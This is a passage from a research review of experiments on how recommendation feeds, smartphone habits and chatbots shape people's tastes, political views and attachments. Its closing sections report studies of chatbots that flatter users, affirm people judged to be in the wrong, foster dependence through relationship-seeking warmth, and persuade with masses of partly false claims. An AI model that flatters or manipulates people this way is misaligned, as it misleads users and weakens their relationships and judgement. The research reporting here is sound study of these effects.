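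All of this is consistent with users learning about films while their tastes stay the same. On average, users' guesses about their ratings matched the ratings they gave after watching, as one would expect if they knew what they liked. Recommending a film also had no detectable effect on beliefs about similar films, though it might have had one if it were changing users' taste for the genre.

Watching a film did affect beliefs about similar ones, and Aridor and colleagues point out that this creates a feedback loop on the viewer's side. Someone who watches a recommended western becomes surer about westerns, so they watch more of them and stay unsure about musicals. After a year, their viewing may look much narrower, although they would enjoy a good musical as much as ever. Their viewing record could suggest that their preferences had changed, but one well-chosen suggestion might reverse the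 narrowing.

The experiment included no measurements after the recommendations stopped and no direct test of whether tastes had changed. Its participants had each already rated more than 100 films, so they were probably harder to influence than a teenager opening a first account.

### Narrower listening on Spotify

A commercial test came closer to the situation that worries people, in which a company tries to raise a metric. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed an experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, they all saw a row of ten suggestions called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen, which disappeared once they played or followed a podcast. One group saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country.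 The other saw podcasts that a neural network had picked using their music listening and demographic details.

Personalization raised podcast streams by 28.9%, from roughly 77 to 99 per thousand users. The whole increase came from people who wouldn't otherwise have tried a podcast. Those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly less.

Personalization also narrowed what listeners played. Holtz and colleagues measured variety with Shannon entropy, which is zero when all of someone's listening falls in one category and rises as it spreads evenly over more. Entropy was 11.5% lower among listeners in the personalized group. For someone who had split their time evenly between comedy and news, a drop that size would mean a split of about 70 to 30. Listeners also became about 6% more different from one another on a separate measure. Personalization changed who became a listener, which complicates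 the entropy comparison, but the narrowing remained when the researchers estimated it for people who would have listened in either group.

Streams that began in parts of the app that the experiment hadn't changed also rose, by 10.5%, and their entropy fell by 3.3%. Holtz and colleagues took this as a sign that recommendations might affect preferences. A simpler explanation is that people found a podcast on the home screen and later opened it from their library, in which case the podcast would be a new option in the sense of Ruth's first row.

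The follow-up results favour the simpler reading. The researchers tracked both groups until mid-July, and the differences in streams, variety and dissimilarity shrank quickly once the experiment ended, in some cases to nothing. They concluded that briefly seeing personalized suggestions doesn't change what people seek out in the long run. The later weeks are weak evidence for this, because Spotify gave everyone the personalized row in late May, including the comparison group. But the effects were already fading in the first weeks of May, after Spotify had withdrawn the row.

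Personalized suggestions don't always narrow what people consume. Holtz and colleagues cite one experiment in which they narrowed what people read on a news website, even in sections that the site hadn't personalized, and another, by Lee and Hosanagar, in which the variety of what each person consumed stayed the same or increased. Narrowing may not benefit the company. An earlier analysis of Spotify data found that listeners with more varied habits were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers, though this is only a correlation.

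### Paying people to leave Facebook

The Spotify experiment gave people with no history of listening to podcasts two weeks of exposure. An experiment that instead takes away a service people have used for years is a better test of whether long exposure has shaped what they want.

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the US midterm elections of 2018. Leaving reduced people's online activity overall, and they spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They also reported somewhat greater well-being. (The political effects belong with the experiments on feeds and attitudes.)

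After four weeks off Facebook, participants were free to use it as before, but they kept using it much less. They also valued it less. Because Facebook is free, economists estimate its value to users by how much they would need to be paid to go without it, and participants needed less after the month away.

This is the strongest evidence here that a platform helps create the demand it satisfies, because people's demand for Facebook weakened when they went without it. The month away may have weakened a habit, or it may have taught people how much they miss the service and what else they could do with the time. Either explanation would support Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues' conclusion that the usual estimates may overstate how much Facebook benefits its users. Those estimates come from people who are using it, much as the canteen's survey came from regulars who were used to the salt.

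The result is evidence both for and against permanence. After years of use, one month away still lowered people's demand for the service. But it took a payment to get them to leave for that month, and people who aren't paid to leave may never find out that they would want the service less after a break.

### How fast a habit fades

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) describes an experiment designed to measure habitual smartphone use. In spring 2020, the researchers used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to recruit about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for a combined average of 153 minutes a day.

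They offered a random quarter of participants $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use of these apps over three weeks, up to $150. This came to about $2.50 for each hour not spent on the apps. During those weeks, the group used the apps for 56 minutes a day (39%) less than the comparison group. They still used them for 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, when no money was offered, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that.

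The economists describe this with a habit stock, a running total of past use in which older use counts for less:

$$s_{t+1} = \rho\,(s_t + x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is use in one three-week period, $s_t$ is the stock at its start, and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the share of both that carries over into the next period's stock. A larger stock makes people want to use the apps more. $\rho$ is estimated at about 0.30, and each minute in the stock adds about 1.15 minutes of use. A 56-minute cut in use therefore lowers the next period's stock by 0.30 × 56 ≈ 17 minutes and its use by about 19. In the period after that, the stock is lower by 0.30 × (17 + 19) ≈ 11 minutes and use by about 12.

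Those figures match the measurements because the economists chose the parameters to fit them, so the match doesn't test the model. Under the same formula, the effect would shrink by a little over a third every three weeks and fall below one minute a day about five months after the payments end. But with estimates like these, the formula always makes a temporary change in use fade away. The data stop six weeks after the payments end, so they can't rule out a small permanent effect.

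### Use that people would rather cut

The same experiment measured self-control problems, which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song define as using something more in the moment than one would have chosen in advance. They gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily limits on their apps, with no reward for using it. App use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, and 78% of the group still had limits tight enough to affect their use in the last weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

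Habit should make the long-run effect larger, because using an app less today also reduces the desire to use it tomorrow. The limits cut use by about 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks. In the model, each minute of lower use, if sustained indefinitely, weakens the habit enough to remove about half a minute more, which in turn removes a quarter of a minute, and so on. The total reduction is nearly twice the first, or 48 minutes a day. On this basis, the economists attribute 31% of use of the six apps to self-control problems, and they still put the figure at about one-third in a 2026 policy brief.

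Unlike the measured 16%, the 31% depends on the model, and one result doesn't fit the model. If the habit weakened as the formula implies, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. The economists suggest that people may have lost the motivation to keep to their limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. They consider 31% conservative because most of their other ways of estimating temptation gave higher figures. The sample was also unusual because participants had answered a social media advertisement early in the coronavirus pandemic, although weighting it to resemble the US adult population raised the estimate. People spent about half of the time saved by the limits on other phone apps.

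At the start, more than half of the participants said that they used their smartphones too much, and those people would ideally have cut their use by 34% on average. Only 0.5% said they used them too little. Participants also knew that their use was habitual, since they predicted fairly accurately how long the payments would go on affecting them. Yet in the weeks before the payments began, they hardly cut back to make the coming reduction easier. Many participants had therefore developed a habit that they didn't approve of.

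These experiments also have trouble detecting changes that happen to nearly everybody, which would matter most. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid individuals whose friends kept posting as usual, and they note that if one person's use encourages other people's, self-control problems would raise use across the population by more than their figures suggest. In the Spotify test, the comparison group was also using an app full of recommendations. If fifteen years of ranked feeds had given almost everyone a taste for shorter and faster entertainment, and that taste lasted through a month away, both groups in an experiment would have it, so comparing them would not reveal it.

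## Experiments on feed algorithms and political attitudes

Political views matter more to the argument than a taste for podcasts because they include what people want governments to do, and governments are one possible source of correction. Researchers have also run much larger randomized trials on the political effects of feeds than on most other effects.

Many of these trials measure affective polarization, meaning hostility toward supporters of the opposing party. They usually report effects in standard deviations, which makes different survey questions comparable. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations, for example, would move the average member of a group from the 50th to about the 55th percentile of the comparison group.

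### Three changes to Facebook during the 2020 election

In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on experiments around the US presidential election. According to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, two professors led the outside team and chose 15 more researchers. Meta said it had no authority to restrict the findings, but it was closely involved in the research questions and design.

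In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of users a feed that showed the newest posts first. The experiment included about 23,000 Facebook users and a sample of Instagram users. Over three months, people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But their political knowledge, polarization and other key attitudes did not differ significantly from those of people who kept the usual feed.

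In a companion study that Guess also led, *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions* (2023), researchers removed all reshared posts from a random group's Facebook feeds for three months. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. They also knew less about the news, though the researchers were unsure how far this would hold for Facebook users in general. By changing what people know, a feed can therefore affect what they are able to object to without changing what they want.

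In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested whether feeds polarize people by surrounding them with others who agree. Software at Facebook estimated the political leaning of every friend, page and group. For about half of 23,377 users, the feed then ranked all posts from sources on the user's own side lower, including nonpolitical posts. Like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what these users saw, while sources from the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%. Sources with no clear leaning made up the rest.

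Nyhan and colleagues surveyed both groups after the election, while the change was still in force. They measured eight outcomes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity, opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the eight. None of 272 subgroup estimates was significant after correction for the number of tests.

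One reason for the null result may be that the change affected few political posts. Posts about politics made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw, and a little over half of those came from like-minded sources. Participants saw 267 posts a day, so about ten would have been political posts from like-minded sources, and the change probably removed three or four of them. People also get political information from television, friends and other websites, and Nyhan and colleagues add that persuasion is hard during a bitter election.

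Users who saw less from their own side for three months did not lose interest in it either. They were more likely than the comparison group to engage with a like-minded post when one appeared, although the posts that still appeared despite the demotion may have been the more engaging ones.

Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content because they thought it unethical to increase it. They warn that increasing it could polarize people more than reducing it depolarizes them. Participants had also used Facebook for years before the trial, which couldn't measure the effects of that earlier use. Long-time users responded no differently from recent joiners, but this is weak evidence against a lasting effect, because if earlier use had permanently changed people's attitudes, neither group would have responded to the reduction.

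### Meta's emergency measures

While these trials were running, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed ranking in early November 2020, meant to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes altered the comparison group's feed in the chronological-feed trial.

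Guess and colleagues reported that the ranked feed had a 40.9% lower share of untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the trial. If the emergency measures caused all of that fall and had been in force throughout the trial, the everyday ranked feed would have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. This adjustment is too large, because the measures began several weeks into the trial. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

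The original team replied that their results were always a comparison with the ranking Facebook used at the time, and that readers shouldn't extend them to other periods. They maintained that their overall conclusions still stood, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Their paper had already acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, said the researchers had not widely discussed the measures. Meta said it had been open about them.

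The dispute mostly concerns exposure to misinformation. It affects the findings on attitudes less directly, but it does mean that the comparison group in the chronological-feed trial saw a Facebook feed with unusually little misinformation. The usual feed might have changed attitudes more. The problem affects the reshare and like-minded trials somewhat less, assuming that the emergency measures applied to both groups in each.

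The measures are also an example of a correction that did not last. They seem to have worked, but Facebook returned to its earlier ranking in March 2021. Bagchi and colleagues cite a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, which reports that some employees believed the company dropped the measures for the sake of growth.

### Stronger changes over shorter periods

A researcher who controls the recommendations can make them more extreme than a platform would. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments on it about gun control and the minimum wage, with 8,883 people in total.

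In three of the experiments, participants answered questions about their views and watched a starting video a week later. They then chose their next videos from four recommendations at a time. For some people, three of the four came from the same political side as the video they had just watched, while others got an even split. The remaining experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory by giving people a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

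The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their attitudes. The choice of starting video did have effects among moderates, which suggests the experiments could detect some influence. Each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects of long exposure or effects on small, susceptible groups.

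In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; later version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues focused on the content most likely to cause hostility. In summer 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could reorder their For You feed. A language model scored each political post on eight features, such as hostility toward the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged those with at least four. After three days of ordinary use, the extension spent a week moving flagged posts down in some people's feeds and adding extra ones to others'. Each group had its own comparison group.

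A day after the trial ended, participants rated their feelings toward the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues note that changes of this size equal about three years of the long-run rise in American partisan animosity. The estimates are imprecise, with a margin of error of around 2 degrees either way. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

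Feelings of warmth therefore moved in both directions within a week, and the change still showed in a survey the next day. Anger and sadness also changed while people were reading their feeds, but those effects had disappeared by the final survey. Nobody measured whether the change in warmth lasted longer.

William Brady and colleagues ran a longer trial on the social network Bluesky during an election. Participants used an assigned feed for eight weeks, according to the instructions in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026). An engagement-based feed amplified toxic political posts, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026). Participants using it also overestimated how hostile the two parties were toward each other, according to Kellogg Insight's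 *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*. People can hold this false belief about others without changing their own views, but it could still affect whether they object, since people may keep a complaint to themselves if they think few others share it.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Most of these trials removed or modified an algorithm that people had used for years. To learn what happens when people start using one, researchers need participants who don't use it yet. X had many such users in 2023 because it let people choose between the ranked For You feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed.

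Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited active American users of X through the polling firm YouGov in July 2023, and 4,965 completed the trial. Of these, 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed and 1,206 the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. The trial therefore tested two changes separately, turning the algorithm on for people who had it off and turning it off for people who had it on.

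Turning the algorithm on moved some views in a conservative direction. Users gave more priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and inflation. They were also more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Turning the algorithm off had an effect of 0.02 on the same index, too small to distinguish from zero.

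Neither starting nor stopping use of the feed algorithm affected party allegiance or affective polarization. The algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations for people who started using it. Engagement may have fallen by 0.06 standard deviations for people who stopped, but that estimate was not statistically significant.

The averages for the four groups show the asymmetry more directly.

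| Result after seven weeks | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithm | Algorithm throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans (average) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Call the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative toward Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

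People who had the chronological feed throughout differed from the other three groups, which were much alike. On the survey questions, seven weeks with the algorithm brought newcomers' answers roughly in line with those of people who had chosen it before the trial, and seven weeks without it hardly changed the latter group's answers. This is what one would expect if the algorithm's influence built up within weeks and then lasted.

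The effects are modest and conflict less with the Facebook results than they may seem to. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only shifts of about 0.12 standard deviations or more. They also mostly measured other outcomes, such as polarization and ideological extremity, which may be harder to change than an opinion about a recent news story. The two platforms also differ in how much politics people see. About half of the posts Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political.

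Republicans and independents seem to account for the shift, while Democrats' views barely changed, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. The algorithm showed more conservative content to both groups. The change in views about the Trump investigations appeared mainly among his more loyal supporters. The algorithm seems to have strengthened existing leanings rather than converted people, as Kalimeris's model of drifting tastes predicts.

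### Why the views might have stayed

To see what the algorithm promotes, Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension that captured the first 100 posts in each participant's two feeds. The algorithmic feed contained 20% more conservative posts than the chronological one, 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organizations. Its posts averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed.

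The algorithm also changed whom people followed. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. At the end of the trial, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. That estimate comes from the small subset of participants who ran the extension. Milli and colleagues had noted that ranking could influence whom people follow, and this experiment measured that effect.

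Gauthier and colleagues propose that this explains the asymmetry. A person who tries the algorithmic feed finds persuasive activists and follows them, so their posts still appear when the person returns to the chronological feed. This might also explain why a chronological feed changed so little on Facebook in 2020, since those users had built their networks while using ranked feeds for years.

The idea also fits the results of trials that remove more than the ranking. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018. Those people lost contact with everything they followed there, and they became less politically polarized. In a similar experiment during the 2020 election, people who left were less likely to report voting for Trump, although the result missed the threshold that the researchers had set in advance. Piccardi's extension likewise moved hostile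 posts lower in the feed, whoever had written them, and users' feelings toward the other party warmed.

### What the asymmetry shows about reversibility

Nobody started using the algorithm and then stopped during the X trial. The participants whose views shifted were still using it when they answered the final survey, and Gauthier and colleagues did not survey them again later. The participants who turned it off were a different group, who had started using it on their own before the trial. According to a press summary by Nature Asia, the effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed", but the trial did not test this, and it is an inference from the results of the two groups together.

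The inference could fail if the algorithm changes one group's attitudes more easily than the other's. The algorithmic feed was the default, so switching to the chronological one took some effort. People who switched were a little older on average, better educated and more likely to use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that they can't adjust for traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control. Perhaps the algorithm never much changed the attitudes of its long-term users, in which case turning it off would have little to undo.

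The similar figures in the table's last three columns count somewhat against this, but random assignment doesn't make people who had chosen different feeds comparable, so users of the algorithm might have held those views anyway. The study also included questions about news from 2023, and any lasting influence on the answers to those must have come from recent exposure.

Seven weeks may also be too short for views to revert. In the smartphone experiment described earlier, habits faded over months after payments ended, and opinions could fade more slowly. Finding no reversion in seven weeks is much weaker evidence of a lasting change than finding none in two years would be.

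If the proposed explanation is right, the influence persists through the list of accounts a user follows, which the user can edit. That makes it very different from lock-in. People who come to dislike an activist's account can unfollow it, and a platform or a regulator could offer people a fresh start. The list stays in place because its owner doesn't want to change it. A preference that the algorithm helped to form would then be maintaining the conditions that formed it, as the argument about permanence requires, although on a small scale and with the user still free to change the list.

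A more decisive trial would put people on the algorithm, take them off it, and restore the original follow lists of a random half. Surveys a year later would show whether views revert without the reset, only with it, or not at all.

### What trials of individuals miss

A trial can detect an effect only if the effect becomes large enough before the trial ends. Piccardi's comparison implies that American partisans have been cooling toward each other by about 0.7 degrees a year. Even if feeds caused all of that cooling, they would have caused less than 0.2 degrees in three months, and his trial's margin of error was ten times as large. The Facebook trials were more precise, but they would also have missed a shift of 0.01 standard deviations every three months. Over 20 years, that shift could add up to 0.8 standard deviations, enough to move the average person to about the 79th percentile of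 the original distribution.

The idea that effects add up in this way is an assumption. Most effects of persuasion fade, and the X results suggest that a feed's influence may stop growing after seven weeks. Trials that last only weeks are too short to show whether effects accumulate, level off or fade.

The survey questions may also be too general. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies of Facebook's and Instagram's roles in the US 2020 election* argues that broad attitudes often don't change during a trial, and that researchers should ask about people's specific experiences with content, which may have a cumulative effect. It cites another study in which a month away from Facebook changed the experiences people reported but not their attitudes toward others.

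Even a very long trial would have trouble with effects that depend on how many people use a system. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, give a mathematical example involving chatbots. A group of people each gather evidence about some quantity, and they also consult one AI system that learns from what they all believe. Nobody notices that the system's answer partly repeats their own opinion, so everyone counts the same evidence more than once. Let $N$ be the number of participants including the AI, $\lambda_1$ the weight the AI puts on each person's belief, and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person puts on the AI's. The group settles with certainty on a false belief if

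$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

and otherwise reaches the truth. With both weights at 0.1, a pilot with 50 people gives 0.5, and all is well. A release to 150 people gives 1.5, and the whole group converges on an error, although nobody trusts the system any more than before. Qiu and colleagues caution that people tend to trust each source less as groups grow, so a large $N$ doesn't guarantee this result. Feeds also work differently from chatbots that learn from everyone. But the example shows how a small trial could correctly find a system harmless and still give the wrong answer about its release.

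Ranking can also change what people write. As Milli and colleagues point out, the chronological-feed trial on Facebook did not test whether algorithms influence attitudes by rewarding certain kinds of content. Suppose a newspaper writes angry headlines because they reach more people on Facebook, and a party chooses its slogans for the same reason. A participant whose feed became chronological in September 2020 would still have read those headlines and slogans, as would the comparison group, so the trial would miss their effect.

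Studies of whole platforms can detect part of this, but without random assignment. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examined changes to Facebook's ranking that affected all users, including a 2021 update meant to show people less political content. It used data from the years before each change to forecast what would have happened without it, then compared the forecast with up to four years of later data. The estimated effects on the total volume of political posts were under 1%. Such forecasts can be wrong if other political changes happen during the same period, and the study measured what people saw but did not survey their attitudes. Historical research on television and state media can compare the attitudes of whole populations, but it has similar difficulties.

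Platforms could run much longer trials. Twitter kept nearly 2 million daily users on a chronological feed as the control group of a long-running experiment. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used this group to show that ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. A survey of the same users could have tested whether years of ranking had changed anyone's views. The survey would still have missed any effect of ranking on the politicians, who were writing for an audience that mostly saw the ranked feed.

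## Experiments on chatbots and AI companions

A feed mostly chooses from what other people have written, while a chatbot writes new replies for one person, adjusts them as the conversation goes on, and may remember that person next time. Suppose Nadia has fallen out with her sister over who should look after their father. A feed can show her strangers' posts about selfish siblings, but a chatbot can use the details of her own story to tell her that she was right, and reassure her when she starts to doubt it. If that makes her feel better, she may go back to the chatbot the next evening instead of phoning a friend.

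Companies usually train chatbots partly on human ratings. Engineers collect people's judgements of replies, train a second model (called a preference model) to predict those judgements, and adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well. A rating given straight after a reply is a proxy for whether the reply helped, much as a click is a proxy for whether a post in a feed was worth seeing. One known side effect of this training is sycophancy, meaning flattery and undue agreement.

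A conversation might change what Nadia believes about the quarrel, what she wants to do about it, or how attached she is to the chatbot. Changes in her wants or attachment are closer to an induced preference shift than changes in her beliefs are. Attachment could also lead her to resist attempts to change the chatbot.

### How long persuasion lasts

Early experiments focused on beliefs. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked people to write with the help of a language model that favoured one side of a policy issue, and this shifted their views. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that brief conversations with a chatbot weakened people's deeply held conspiracy beliefs by 20% on average. The effect lasted at least two months, according to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026). Costello's participants presumably ended up with more accurate beliefs,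 so a chatbot's influence can also leave people better able to object.

In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published a study in *Science* of what makes chatbots persuasive. Supplying information was the most effective strategy, and conversations shifted opinions more when they contained more fact-checkable claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a chatbot or a person trying to raise their agreement, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

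The chatbots raised agreement by about 14 points relative to the control group, compared with about 5 for ordinary people and about 8 for elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them. Most of the chatbots' advantage seems to have come from volume. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held a chatbot to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI.

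The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect that their partner was making things up.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, and 2,782 people rated the same proposals. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Another experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Chatbots raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers by 7 pence, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

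Most of the shift in attitudes had faded within a year, which counts against the idea that one conversation can permanently change someone's politics. Repeated conversations could have a more lasting effect. If the chatbots' effect faded at a steady rate, it shrank by about 17% a month, and a monthly conversation that restored it to its original size would keep it above 10 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also expect the consequences to depend on how often people talk to AI.

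The researchers instructed their chatbots to persuade people. Training on ratings encourages a chatbot to change someone's opinion only if doing so earns better ratings.

Moral principles are closer to what people want than policy opinions are. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes an experiment in which people talked to chatbots programmed to favour either deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules, or utilitarianism, which judges them by their consequences. Users' moral inclinations moved toward the chatbot's. Two weeks later, the utilitarian shift was stable, while the deontological shift had partly faded but users' deontological inclinations were still well above where they started. The deontological comparison included only about 60 people, and two weeks is a short follow-up.

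AI can also change people in ways that most would welcome. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, a reflective conversation with an AI made participants more open to the possibility of being wrong, and the effect had not shrunk after 14 days.

### Liking a companion less and wanting it more

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure people get from something, from wanting, the urge to seek it out. The two usually go together, but they can diverge, as in some addictions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether liking and wanting diverge with AI companions.

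They first found a pattern in a language model's internal activity that goes with relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings and showing interest in a bond with the user. They then made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm, by adding or subtracting set amounts of this pattern. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a randomly assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday, about personal and emotional topics or about politics.

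At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the warm versions less engaging than they had at first and the cold ones more engaging. They never found the warm versions more helpful.

Attachment moved in the opposite direction: people with a warm version felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and the gap widened over the month. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, by about 6 points compared with people with a cold version. In a parallel trial in which people had only one conversation, the warm versions had no detectable effect on this interest a month later.

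The growing interest in AI companionship is the closest these experiments come to showing that AI changed what people want. Because participants were randomly assigned, the change can be attributed to the AI's behaviour, and they came to want more AI of the same general kind. But they only stated an intention, and the researchers didn't observe whether anyone acted on it. The results also cover only the four weeks of the trial, so they don't show whether the attachment later faded, as smartphone habits did after payments ended.

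Kirk and colleagues also grouped participants by how their ratings changed over the month. They measured wanting by how sad participants were at the end of conversations.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less include people who had talked to cold versions, so warmth can't account for all of them. The researchers estimate that warmth adds about one such person for every 23 who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one. Among people who talked about emotional topics, as users of companion apps often do, the estimate is one in 11. Part of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose daily access, and mild sadness about that is weak evidence of dependence.

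The warm versions did not make people measurably happier, less lonely or better connected, though people felt a little better right after talking to them. A company that used ratings from a first conversation as its proxy would overestimate how much people go on liking a warm chatbot. Ratings after a month would correct some of the error. Counting return visits might not, because people may come to want the chatbot more even as they enjoy it less.

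A moderate warmth setting had the largest effects, and the warmest version put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer models were more relationship-seeking, and the typical 2025 model was already fairly close to the setting with the largest effects.

In a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied attachment to an ordinary assistant (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, running GPT-4o, the model that some users later campaigned to keep. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. People who used ChatGPT longer each day ended up lonelier, spent less time with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

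But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show what happens to people who don't.

Comparing the assigned groups should give firmer evidence. In the March 2025 version, people assigned a voice chatbot were less dependent than people assigned a text chatbot, after adjusting for time spent. But the voice groups also talked for longer, and adjusting for something the assignment affected weakens the benefit of randomizing. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarizes the same trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions. The trial is therefore better evidence about who becomes attached to chatbots than about what causes attachment.

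### Do people go back to the chatbot that flatters them?

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In every post selected, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average across 11 leading AI models, 51% of responses said the poster was not in the wrong.

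The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or didn't. After eight rounds, people with the flattering chatbot rated how right they had been about one point higher on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. So both a belief and an intention had changed. They also rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

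Nobody checked whether these people were in the wrong, so it is unclear whether the chatbot served them worse. The researchers had asked for fairly ambiguous conflicts, and some participants may have deserved the support. In a companion experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in disputes where the forum had found against the author. Flattery affected their judgements more, and they still preferred the flattering answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a version in *Science* that includes a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants. They found that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

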